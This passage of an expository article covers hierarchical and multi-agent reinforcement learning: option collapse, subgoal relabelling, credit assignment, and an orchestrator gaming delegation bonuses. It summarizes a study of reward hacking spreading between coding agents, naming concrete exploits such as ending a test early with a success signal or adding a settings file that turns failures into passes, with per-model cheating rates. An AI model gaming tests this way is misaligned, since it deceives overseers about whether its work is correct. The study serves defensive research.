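Harb and colleagues tested this on Atari games. Without the cost, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100%. In Amidar, where the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the options then changed at every step. With the cost, an option usually lasted until an intersection, where the player has a real decision to make. The scores improved too, though unevenly:

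| Cost of switching (η) | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In these results, the agent counted only the penalty for the current switch. A version that also counted the penalties for later switches was more erratic. In Asterix, it scored 700 with η = 0.01 and 8,700 with η = 0.025. In Hero, it scored 0 with η = 0.005. Some of this is probably variation between training runs, but the scores suggest that a designer would have to search for a good value of η in each game.

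η is meant to prevent one-step options, but the right value is hard to guess because it depends on the size of the returns. Harb and colleagues note that games with many high rewards would need a larger η for it to have much effect. It is just as easy to set η too high. In the fetching task, with γ = 0.9, delivering the cup on the fortieth step is worth about 0.016. If η is 0.02, no switch at that distance can gain as much as η, so A + η is positive whatever the robot is doing. Training then lowers β for every option, including one that drives into a corner, and can produce an option that never ends.

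When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an option-critic with a deliberation cost in the four rooms environment, its options tended to settle on stopping either everywhere or nowhere. The researchers describe the method as highly sensitive to the value of η.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a cost that the system learns for each state-option pair. This could solve the problem of scale, but it gives the system one more quantity to learn.

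### Predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues took a different approach and removed the task reward from the stopping rule altogether. Their *termination critic* still trains each option's policy on the task reward, but it trains β to make the place where the option ends as predictable as possible. The measure is the entropy of the final state,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits. One that ends at either of two doorways equally often has 1 bit, and one that ends anywhere among 64 squares with equal probability has 6.

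The probabilities cover all the states where the option may start, which discourages one-step options. From any one square, a single step to the right ends in a predictable place, but over all starting squares, the endings are as scattered as the starts, so the entropy is high. To reduce it, the option has to keep going until different starts lead to the same place.

The termination critic learns a model of where each option is likely to end. It tends to raise the termination probability β in states where the option already ends often, and to lower it in states that are likely to lead there under the option. In the four-rooms environment, this produced options that ended in small regions, though not always in a single state. When the goal moved among eight locations during training, the termination critic learned faster than the option-critic with a deliberation cost, on average across a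 range of settings for both.

However, predictability is a stand-in for usefulness, much as a sub-reward is. An option that always ends in a useless corner is as predictable as one that always ends at a doorway, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their algorithm favours the states that the option visits most, which in a building are often, but not necessarily, doorways.

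The objective also has a degenerate solution at the other extreme, because it makes sense only if every option eventually ends. If an option never ends, there are no final states, so all the probabilities are 0 and the formula for H also gives 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that their algorithm did not reach this solution in their experiments, but that finding a general way to rule it out remains an open problem.

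A predictability objective doesn't require the options to differ from one another either. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) therefore trains the options' termination conditions for diversity. Its objective relies on estimating which option was running from where it started and ended, which would be impossible if several options were identical.

All these repairs add a preference that the task reward lacks, such as for fewer switches, predictable endings or options that differ from one another. Klissarov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good or which problems benefit from one, so it is hard to say which preference is right.

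### What a collapse costs

If a collapsed hierarchy is just a flat learner, it should be able to do the task as well as one designed to be flat. For a single task, the designer might then lose very little, depending on what the hierarchy contributed before it collapsed.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, push a small block to a target, or do the same block task in a maze. Hierarchical learners did well, while flat learners made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical system, the manager set a new target position every ten steps, and the worker's sub-reward depended on how close the robot came to that position.

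Nachum and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy made learning itself easier by training a flat "shadow" learner alongside it. The shadow drew 70% of its training experience from its own actions and 30% from the hierarchy's. If choosing target positions were easier to learn than choosing joint movements, the shadow should have fallen behind. When it learned from rewards added up over three steps instead of one, it did about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. The hierarchy had mostly helped by supplying useful experience.

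They then tried to get that experience without a hierarchy, in two ways:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat policy on the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen positions. While collecting experience, the system switches between them at random, with the task policy four times as likely to be chosen.
- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat policies on the task reward and switches between them at random.

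Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing the obstacle aside. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration. Using a separate network for each policy also helped, both in the hierarchy and in its flat substitutes.

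Both substitutes worked better when they kept to one policy for several steps than when they could switch at every step. This is roughly the difference between a working option and one that has shrunk to a single step. The evidence is indirect, because the options in these experiments had a fixed length and could not shrink, but it suggests that the timing of a collapse matters a great deal. A hierarchy that collapses after finding the goal has already provided most of its benefit for that task, while an early collapse leaves the learner with the same sparse reward and jittery exploration as a flat learner.

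Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the option-critic collapses late in training, but in Harb and colleagues' Atari games the stopping probability reached 100% very quickly.

An early collapse may leave the system worse off than a flat learner. Without a deliberation cost, Harb and colleagues' system scored 2,625 in Hero, while the flat learner it was based on had a published score of 28,766. They warn that the scores may not be directly comparable because the games began from different positions, but the gap is very large, possibly because each option's policy learns only from the steps when it is running, so the options split the experience.

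The loss is clearer when the designer wants to reuse the skills. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the options from their experiment to plan routes to goals throughout the four rooms. The option-critic's collapsed options were only slightly better than single actions. The termination critic's options did about as well as the better sets of ready-made options for reaching random places. Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer, so their results don't show that hierarchy is unnecessary for a learner that will face many tasks.

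Switching Ensemble has no manager, yet it matched the hierarchy on three tasks, so a high score is poor evidence that a manager improves performance. To detect a collapse, a designer has to examine the hierarchy directly, for example by recording how long options last and how many the system uses, or by replacing the manager with random choices to see whether the score falls.

### An orchestrator that works alone

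Moonshot AI had a similar problem, which it calls *serial collapse*, when training the orchestrator described in *Kimi K2.5*. Early in training, the orchestrator is bad at dividing a task among sub-agents that work at the same time, so it earns more task reward by doing the work alone. It learns to do that and never gets the practice it would need to earn more by delegating.

The company responded with a bonus for creating sub-agents. The orchestrator could earn it by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, a form of reward hacking that the company calls *spurious parallelism*. To discourage this, a second bonus depends on the share of sub-tasks that the sub-agents finish. These bonuses are the terms λ₁ · r(parallel) and λ₂ · r(finish) in the reward formula given earlier, and their weights decrease to zero during training.

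Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the orchestrator earns an average task reward of 0.70 alone and 0.60 when it delegates clumsily, and each bonus is worth up to 0.20:

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the bonus for sub-agents | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Delegates clumsily | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Works alone, creates idle sub-agents | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
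| Works alone, hands out trivial sub-tasks | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

With only the task reward, the orchestrator scores highest by working alone. The bonus for sub-agents makes clumsy delegation score higher than working alone, but leaving sub-agents idle scores higher still. The bonus for finished sub-tasks makes real delegation score higher than leaving sub-agents idle. However, an orchestrator that does the work itself and hands out sub-tasks too easy to fail would still collect the task reward and both bonuses. Moonshot does not report that this happened. Whether it could happen depends on how the system decides that a sub-task is finished, which Moonshot does not explain in its account of the reward.

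Fading the bonuses eventually removes the reward for trivial sub-tasks, because only the task reward counts once both weights are zero. If the orchestrator by then earns 0.80 by delegating, it will keep delegating, but if it still earns 0.60, it will probably go back to working alone. The speed of the fading therefore matters, but the company's account includes neither a schedule nor the starting values of λ₁ and λ₂.

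Delegation also has to be worth something in the end, and Moonshot arranged the training so that it was. The company limits the orchestrator by *critical steps*, which measure how long a task takes when sub-agents work side by side. The work proceeds in stages, and the total is

critical steps = Σ (steps by the orchestrator + steps by the slowest sub-agent),

summed over the stages. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step handing out four sub-tasks, which take 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The sub-agents do 60 steps of work, but the stage counts as only 1 + 30 = 31. Splitting the longest sub-task into three parts of 10 steps reduces this to 1 + 12 = 13. Creating twenty more sub-agents that do nothing leaves it at 31, so there is no gain from adding them. There is no penalty either, even though idle sub-agents use up computation, so this measure would not have prevented spurious parallelism by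 itself.

Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or analysing long documents. The tasks included no instruction to delegate, but an orchestrator that worked alone would often run out of steps and lose the task reward.

Moonshot could remove its bonuses because the tasks themselves favoured delegation. In the option-critic, one-step options can earn the full task reward, and only the deliberation cost keeps options long. That cost therefore has to stay, and it keeps discouraging some useful switches.

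The sub-agents are frozen, so their behaviour doesn't shift while the orchestrator learns to use them. The orchestrator treats their reports as observations from its environment. Since the sub-agents don't learn during this training, only the orchestrator can collapse, but the sub-agents also can't adapt to the sub-tasks they receive. To save computation, the company began with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

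The company's training curves show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together, as would be expected if the system had escaped serial collapse. The speed-up of up to 4.5 times and the higher search accuracy also suggest that the finished orchestrator delegates usefully. But these figures compare the whole system with a single agent. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report comparison runs that omit either bonus or keep the weights fixed, or say how often serial collapse occurred. The bonuses may have been essential to avoiding it, or the step limits and the choice of tasks may have been mostly responsible.

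## When one part exploits another

Moonshot froze its sub-agents, but in many hierarchies the manager and the worker learn at the same time, so the effect of an order can change as training proceeds. Early on, the order "go to the kitchen" may leave the robot in the hallway because the worker can barely steer. Once the worker has improved, the same order takes the robot to the kitchen, and what the manager learned from the early trips is no longer true. Researchers call this kind of problem *non-stationary* because its rules change during training.

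The trouble is worst when the manager learns from stored experience. *Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning can use old experience many times, which saves a lot of time on a real robot. But the manager's stored experience then comes from many versions of the worker, most of which no longer exist.

### Orders that work for the wrong reason

A manager can also learn to give impossible orders when its worker is only half-trained. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, with the cup 4 metres to the east and a wall 5 metres to the east. The worker covers only half of any distance the manager orders. If the manager orders 4 metres, the robot stops after 2 and can't reach the cup. If the manager orders 8 metres, a point behind the wall, the robot stops after 4, next to the cup. The manager then receives the task reward, so it learns to order 8 metres.

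The worker gets a low sub-reward for this trip because it stopped 4 metres short of its target. It learns to drive further, and eventually the same order sends the robot into the wall. Until then, the manager benefits from the worker's flaw, and anyone who reads the manager's plan will think the robot is heading for the next room.

Under Dayan and Hinton's rule, the manager would ignore this trip because the worker did not reach the target the manager had set. This is safe but discards nearly all experience from early training, when the worker seldom reaches any target. Later fixes try to keep that experience and correct it.

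### Rewriting old orders

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a system called HIRO that rewrites the orders in the manager's memory. Its manager sets a goal g every c steps, which is the change in position it wants. After each step, the worker earns

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖,

which is minus the distance between the robot's new position and its target. The program then recalculates the goal so that the target stays at the same point in the room.

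For every stretch of c steps, the memory holds the order, the states, the worker's actions and the task reward. Before the manager learns from an old stretch, the program looks for an order that would make today's worker repeat those actions:

1. It collects ten candidate orders. These are the original order, the change in position that actually resulted, and eight random variations on that change.
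2. It works out what today's worker would do under each candidate in each recorded state, and gives the candidate the score −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖². Here aᵢ is the recorded action, and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the action that today's worker would choose.
3. It replaces the original order with the candidate that has the highest score.

Suppose c is 10, and the half-trained worker drove 0.4 metres per step when ordered to go 8 metres. Today's worker would start at 0.8 metres per step on that order and at 0.4 on an order for 4 metres. For the first step, the original order scores −½ × 0.4² = −0.08 and the order for 4 metres scores 0. The memory now records that an order for 4 metres took the robot to the cup, which is true of today's worker.

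Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate. If the worker used to fall over but now never does, no order will reproduce the fall, so the program has to choose the candidate order that fits least badly. Relabelling also doesn't penalise the manager for giving impossible orders, but only removes credit that those orders no longer deserve.

They tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze, push an obstacle aside and use a block as a bridge. They report that it learned from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time, and did substantially better than earlier hierarchical methods. Relabelling was only one difference from those methods. HIRO also states its goals as plain positions, so the worker gets a meaningful sub-reward from the start, whereas the manager of Vezhnevets and colleagues first had to learn a representation for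 its goals.

A later comparison better isolates the effect of relabelling. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) trained the four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with several kinds of relabelling and with none, and averaged the results over at least five runs. Relabelling made learning faster, and HIRO's kind worked better than kinds that simply substitute the state the worker reached. The paper's own variant did slightly better than HIRO's but was sensitive to one of its settings.

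### Testing whether the worker can obey

Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, penalise orders that the worker cannot carry out. Their method, hierarchical actor-critic, stores three kinds of record:

- A *hindsight action* record replaces the manager's order with the state that the worker actually reached, as if the manager had asked for it.
- A *hindsight goal* record does something similar for the worker. It treats a state that the worker reached as its goal, so that the worker sees examples of success even when it missed the real target.
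- A *sub-goal testing* record shows whether today's worker can carry out the order.

The first two alone are not enough. Suppose the cup is 12 metres away, the worker can cover 4 metres per order, and the manager loses 1 point for each order it gives. It would lose 3 points by giving three short orders, but would seem to lose only 1 by ordering the worker straight to the cup. Hindsight action records can't correct this estimate, because they contain only places that the worker reached within its time limit. Levy and colleagues say these records are designed to encourage the manager to ignore what the worker can currently do and propose the shortest route found so far.

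To test an order, the program switches off the worker's random exploration and lets the worker try to carry it out. If the worker misses, the program stores the order with a penalty, say −10. The direct order now looks worse than the three short ones. In the kitchen example, the order for 8 metres gets the penalty even though the robot stopped next to the cup, so the manager has a reason to stop giving that order.

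The designer has to choose the penalty and the frequency of the tests, both of which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) lists among the method's settings. If the program valued a missed order at −2 in the example, the impossible order would still look better than the three possible ones. The penalties can also become outdated, because an order the worker cannot carry out today may be easy after more training, while the old penalty is still in memory.

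*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted all three kinds of record and found them all effective. HIRO's relabelling did better in the U-shaped maze, but that comparison concerned the hindsight records, so it provides little evidence about the value of the tests.

### Keeping goals close

The designer can prevent the manager from setting impossible goals by removing them from its options. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) allows only goals within k steps of the current state. This also gives the manager fewer goals to search through and the worker fewer to learn.

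Zhang and colleagues prove that restricting the manager to nearby goals preserves the best policy for the hierarchy in a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same effect. Intuitively, if the manager sends the robot to a distant room and gives its next order after k steps, the robot has by then reached some point along the way, which the manager could have set as the goal instead.

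This doesn't quite work when chance plays a part. With a distant goal, a worker can go around whichever side of the table is free, but an order to go to a point on the left side commits it to the left. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound on the loss that depends on how the environment's states lead to one another.

Both versions train a neural network to judge which states are within k steps of each other, because in practice nobody has a table of these distances. The network can be wrong, and could easily misjudge a point just behind a thin wall. Both papers report that the restriction improved the leading methods of the time, and the 2021 paper included simulated walking and manipulation tasks. However, a nearby goal can still be too hard for a worker that has barely started to learn. The restriction removes orders that no worker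 could carry out, so it complements relabelling and testing but doesn't replace them.

### Agents that share one reward

The manager and worker in these systems have different rewards. When parts share one reward, none can gain by making the team fail, but one can do very little and still receive credit. This is called *free-riding*, or the lazy-agent problem in research on teams of learners.

Suppose agent A solves problems and agent B checks the solutions. The team earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A succeeds 80% of the time while B idles and 90% of the time when B works. B works in half of the runs, so the average reward is 0.85. A typical training algorithm credits each agent with the difference between the team's reward and this average:

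| B's behaviour | Credit after a correct answer | Credit after a wrong answer | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | +0.15 | −0.85 | +0.05 |
| Idles | +0.15 | −0.85 | −0.05 |

On average, B gets 0.1 more credit for working than for idling, as it should. But B gets +0.15 for idling whenever A succeeds without help, and −0.85 for working whenever the team fails anyway. These swings are so large compared with the average difference that B would need about 100 runs of working and 100 of idling before the difference was twice its standard error. With bad luck, B could drift into idling long before that.

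Splitting the reward creates a stronger incentive to idle. If each agent receives half, B gains only 0.05 by working. If working carries a penalty of 0.08, for example because the designer penalizes long messages, B does better by idling. The team would still be better off if B worked, since the team's gain of 0.1 exceeds the penalty of 0.08.

The usual fix is to reward each agent with its *marginal contribution*, the team's result with the agent minus the result without it. B's contribution is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 when it works and 0 when it idles. B therefore works if the effort subtracts less than 0.1 from its reward, which is also when its work benefits the team overall.

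Marginal contributions don't usually add up to the team's reward. If B could solve half the problems alone, A's contribution would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the two contributions would add up to only 0.5 out of 0.9. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled:

- A adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it gets 0.6.
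- B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it gets 0.3.

These add up to 0.9, but B now earns 0.3 for work that improves the result by 0.1. If the work takes effort worth 0.2, B will do it even though the team would be better off without it. An exact division of credit can therefore encourage waste.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* mentions SHARP, which applies Shapley credit to teams of language models. Calculating this credit exactly requires the result for every possible sub-team, and there are 1,024 of these for ten agents and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. SHARP uses samples instead, and the survey leaves open whether this remains practical for teams of about a hundred. The definition of Shapley credit also assumes a fixed team, while an orchestrator such as Moonshot's creates agents as it runs.

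A finer division would give credit to single messages. A critic's remark that a plan can't work may save a run of 1,500 steps, yet equal credit treats it like any routine message. Another method in the survey, C3, estimates a message's value by substituting other messages and comparing the results. None of the papers in the survey has an equivalent for the decision not to create a sub-agent, because there is no sub-agent whose work could be removed.

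Shared reward can also lead an orchestrator to send nearly every sub-task to one agent that happens to be slightly better than average, so the others get little practice. The survey found no general fix for this.

### Judges that resemble the agents they judge

Many teams use one language model to judge another. According to the survey, the reward becomes uninformative when both models come from the same family, because they drift in the same direction. If both tend to accept a certain kind of bad argument, training makes the judged model use it more often, and the judge doesn't penalize it. If the judge is also learning, its standards can shift the same way. The reward goes up, but that doesn't show whether the answers have improved.

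The survey lists this among failures that published work has reported or measured, but gives no figures for it. Most of the remedies it covers only detect the problem. One exception is CriticLean, which trains a critic against Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean's results don't depend on a language model's judgment, but few tasks can be stated as formal proofs.

Using a judge from a different company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compared judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 491 cases in which a coding agent had cheated. Each judge decided whether the agent's written reasoning concealed the cheating. The judges agreed with one another in 93% to 97% of cases. On 150 cases that a person had also labelled, they agreed with the person in 87% to 93%. The judges found concealment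 in 30% to 35% of their cases, and the person found it in 24%. The samples differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that models from different companies can be biased in the same direction.

### Reward hacking that spreads

In the same study, from September 2026, Hu and colleagues at Meta asked whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The agents wrote programs for hard competition problems, and an automatic test marked each program as a pass or a fail. The test was vulnerable because it ran in the same place as the submitted files. A submission could end the test early with a signal for success, return an object that counted as equal to any answer, or include a settings file that changed failures into passes.

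Hu and colleagues first made agents that used these tricks. They trained four small models on about 47,000 invented documents, which discussed coding tests and described the tricks as misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning with the weak test as the reward. All four learned to cheat. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the settings file, and a version of Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test early. The researchers confirmed a hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a strict test that compared the answers directly. They inspected 400 confirmed cases by hand, and all were genuine hacks.

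Next, they showed other models up to ten of a cheating agent's solutions to different problems, with a note that each had passed. The other models had not gone through this training. With ten examples, they produced confirmed hacks at these rates:

| Model that saw the examples | Examples from the Qwen model | Examples from the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
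| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The settings file probably spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a test set-up, while a bare command to exit has no obvious connection with the problem. A model with a low cheating rate may be refusing to cheat or unable to work out how, and it may still cheat under other conditions. When GPT-5.5 could revise its work after seeing the test's error messages, it cheated on about 25% of the tasks it had initially failed, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

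The cheating also spread when the Qwen model wrote plans in ordinary language rather than code and other models carried them out. Most of these plans proposed the settings file. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on up to 40.9% of problems when following them, but on none when the original Qwen model wrote the plans. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on about 10%.

These results are only a loose example of one part exploiting another, because the cheating agent gains nothing when others copy it. But its examples have all passed the test, so an agent that relies on the test has little basis for rejecting them.

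### Choosing the wrong agent or the wrong answer

The false passes also misled agents that did not cheat. In one experiment, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coding agents. It could see their earlier submissions, how often they had passed the weak test, and labels for their size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose its original version under the same label. They still did so without the size and cost labels. If the team shares its solutions, choosing the cheating agent more often exposes the other agents to more hacked code.

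In another experiment, four agents solved the same problem separately, and a fifth model wrote the final answer after reading their work. The researchers looked only at problems where the cheating agent had passed. If at least one honest candidate had also passed, the final answer was a hack in fewer than 1% of cases. If none had, the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma model and 23.1% with the Qwen model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12.8% and 34.5%, and several other models never did. More candidates therefore protect well on problems the honest agents can solve, but much less on harder ones.

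### When hacks multiply and when they die out

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains. Each agent saw only passing solutions from the agent before it, so the original cheat influenced the first agent directly and the rest only through intermediaries. Whether hacks became more common along the chain depended mainly on

R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of those examples is a hack, and u₀ is the probability that it passes when none are.

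If a small fraction x of the available solutions are hacks, an agent sees exactly one hack with probability about kx, so it produces a new hack with probability about kxθ₁. It produces an honest pass with probability about u₀. The new fraction of hacks among passing solutions is therefore about kθ₁x / u₀, or Rx, where R = kθ₁ / u₀. Hacks become rarer if R is below 1 and more common if R is above 1, as with the reproduction number of an infectious disease.

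With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, an agent that normally passes 80% of the time has R = 0.625, so a small fraction of hacks will die out. On problems where it passes only 25% of the time, R is 2, and the fraction of hacks roughly doubles at each step while it remains small. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them.

The measurements broadly supported this. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R of 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked examples included comments that justified the trick. Without such comments, R was below 1. Its chains started from the Gemma model's bare exit command, but later agents hid the command in normal-looking code and added increasingly persuasive justifications. After six steps, the examples made Qwen3-235B cheat 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the Gemma model's own examples.

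The researchers then added correct solutions to the pool that supplied each agent's examples. They predicted that hacks would stop spreading once correct solutions made up about 53% of the pool. Hacks multiplied when no correct solutions were added, persisted when correct solutions made up 36% of the pool, and declined at 53% and 69%. The prediction holds only when hacks start out rare, since a large initial fraction can still grow when R is below 1.

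### Reviewing the code

The researchers tested two kinds of review on teams where the cheating Qwen model wrote the plans. In the first, each coder had to check whether its own program solved the problem or only exploited the test, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced cheating for every model they tried, but most still cheated sometimes.

In the second, a separate model accepted or rejected the code. These reviewers blocked most hacks, and several let through almost none, but most accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the weak test. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so a team that uses them has to do extra work or lose some of those solutions.

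A reviewer can stop hacks from spreading without catching all of them. If it accepts a fraction h of the hacks and a fraction n of the other passing solutions, R becomes R × h/n. If R is 3.40 and the reviewer accepts 90% of the other solutions, hacks that start out rare die out when it accepts fewer than about 26% of them. Such a reviewer may protect later agents, but the hacks it accepts still reach users.

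Hu and colleagues recommend treating code, plans and shared notes from other agents as untrusted, and checking final submissions with a test that doesn't share the weakness of the one used for rewards. Their experiments covered only Python problems and three known tricks. Because the experiments began with agents that the researchers had trained to cheat, they don't show that a group of honest agents would start cheating unprompted. However, an agent that behaved well when tested alone could behave badly after reading another agent's work, so testing each part separately can't establish that the whole is safe. Incidents in 2026 with large groups of AI agents have made this a practical concern.

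## Human judgement of sub-skills and single steps

People can help train a decomposed system in three ways. They can choose its sub-skills before training starts, judge the learner's attempts at each sub-skill, or approve single steps based on where each is likely to lead. Choosing sub-skills requires knowledge of the task, judging attempts requires the ability to recognise success, and approving steps requires foresight, which people often lack.

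### Experts who name the skills

In *machine teaching*, people who know a job well divide it into skills, and a program practises each skill separately. Microsoft's *How Machine Teaching works*, a training guide for engineers, explains this with a walking robot. The expert names three skills and gives each its own goal:

- lift a leg, pushing off fast enough to vault over the other one;
- plant the leg with enough force to support the robot's weight;
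- swing the leg, which produces most of the forward motion.

The expert knows that speed matters when the robot pushes off and much less when it plants its foot. A learner with a single reward for moving forward would have to discover this by trial and error.

A manager, which Microsoft calls a selector, chooses among the skills. Engineers can write it as ordinary if-then rules when the choice is easy, and Microsoft recommends using the simplest technology that works for each part. A hand-written part, like any hand-written option, can't learn to exploit a sub-reward. But in the walking robot, all three skills and the selector learn by reinforcement learning.

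Someone still has to turn the expert's goals into rewards. If the sub-reward for "swing" were the distance the body moves forward, a robot that fell forward would earn it too. The expert would recognise the mistake at once, but only after seeing an attempt. Microsoft's guide contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much expert decomposition helps.

### Landmarks shown by example

*Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes ILG-Learn, a method in which the teacher chooses the sub-tasks and judges the attempts. The teacher draws a graph of *landmarks*, which are situations the learner should reach on the way to the goal. Each link between two landmarks is a sub-task. The teacher shows the learner a few examples of what its sensors register at each landmark, instead of writing a reward or demonstrating the whole movement.

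In one task, a simulated robot arm has to stack two blocks, A and B. The graph offers two routes. The robot can grasp A and put it on B, or grasp B and put it on A. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks a link and asks for examples of the landmark at its end.
2. It practises for 100,000 time steps. A neural network provides the training signal by estimating how likely the robot is to reach a situation like those in the examples.
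3. It makes 30 test attempts, and the teacher says whether each one succeeded.
4. It uses the success rate to decide whether to practise the same link again, go on to the next one or try another route.

The robot begins practising a link from wherever its earlier skills have left it, so "stack" trains on the grasps the robot actually achieves, including awkward ones.

The signal in step 2 measures resemblance to the examples, so a gripper that closes just beside the block might score well. The teacher's verdicts can reveal this because the learner doesn't train its skills on them. But after a failed test, the learner practises more with the same signal or takes another route, if the graph has one, so the verdicts don't correct the skill directly.

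Watson and colleagues also tried to save the teacher's time with a neural network that classified attempts as successes or failures. Even with hundreds of labelled successes, they often found no cut-off that reliably separated the two. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, at least in checks of this kind.

They compared ILG-Learn with three kinds of learner. One saw only examples of the finished task, another imitated complete demonstrations, and the last was a hierarchical learner with hand-written rewards for progress towards each landmark. These are the average success rates over five runs, with the middle column showing the best result among learners that received up to 1,000 examples or demonstrations:

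| Task | ILG-Learn | Best learner without landmarks | Hierarchical learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack A on B | 97.5% | 39.2% | under 2% |
| Maze, 3 by 3 rooms | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Maze, 5 by 5 rooms | 100% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Maze, 7 by 7 rooms | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0% |
| Same maze, few landmarks | 0% | 68.9% | 0% |

Watson and colleagues put ILG-Learn's overall improvement over hierarchical and imitation learning at about 50%, but it varies widely between tasks. ILG-Learn had no real advantage in the smallest maze, and it failed completely in the largest one when the landmarks were too far apart. Much of the gain therefore depends on the teacher's choice of landmarks. Choosing too many is less harmful than choosing too few. In another maze, a fine graph took about seven times as much training as a coarse one, but the learner could succeed with either. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge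 that the hierarchical learner might have done better with more carefully designed rewards.

If a graph has several routes, the teacher doesn't have to predict what the robot will find difficult. In one version of the stacking task, block A hid block B from the camera. Given both routes, the learner chose to grasp A first in all five runs and succeeded 95.2% of the time. When the graph only let it grasp B first, it succeeded 14.7% of the time.

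However, the "human" teacher in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly. The version with the hidden block took an average of 360 verdicts per run, and a human teacher would probably get some of them wrong. Watson and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

### Trainers who praise too much

A trainer can also score the learner's behaviour as it happens. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, a person watches a robot or program and rewards or punishes what it does. People tend to be generous with feedback. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a test in which participants trained a program to play Tetris, and 17% kept giving positive feedback although it played terribly.

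Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), found that this generosity can lead to what they call "positive circuits". Suppose the fetching robot is one step from finishing. The trainer gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. Finishing earns 1 and ends the attempt, so there is no more praise to collect. If the robot instead steps back and forward forever, it earns

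(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor:

| γ | Finishing | Stepping back and forward forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

A learner that gives enough weight to future praise will loop forever and never finish the task. The loop resembles the one in the bicycle experiment, and an equal penalty for moving back would remove it here too. In this case, though, the loop comes from how the trainer habitually gives praise, rather than from a reward formula written by a designer.

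*Myopic* training, which gives little or no weight to future reward, also removes the loop. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the original version of TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0. The robot then compares +1 for going forward with −0.5 for going back, and goes forward. A trainer could add 10 to every score without changing this choice, because only the difference between the scores matters.

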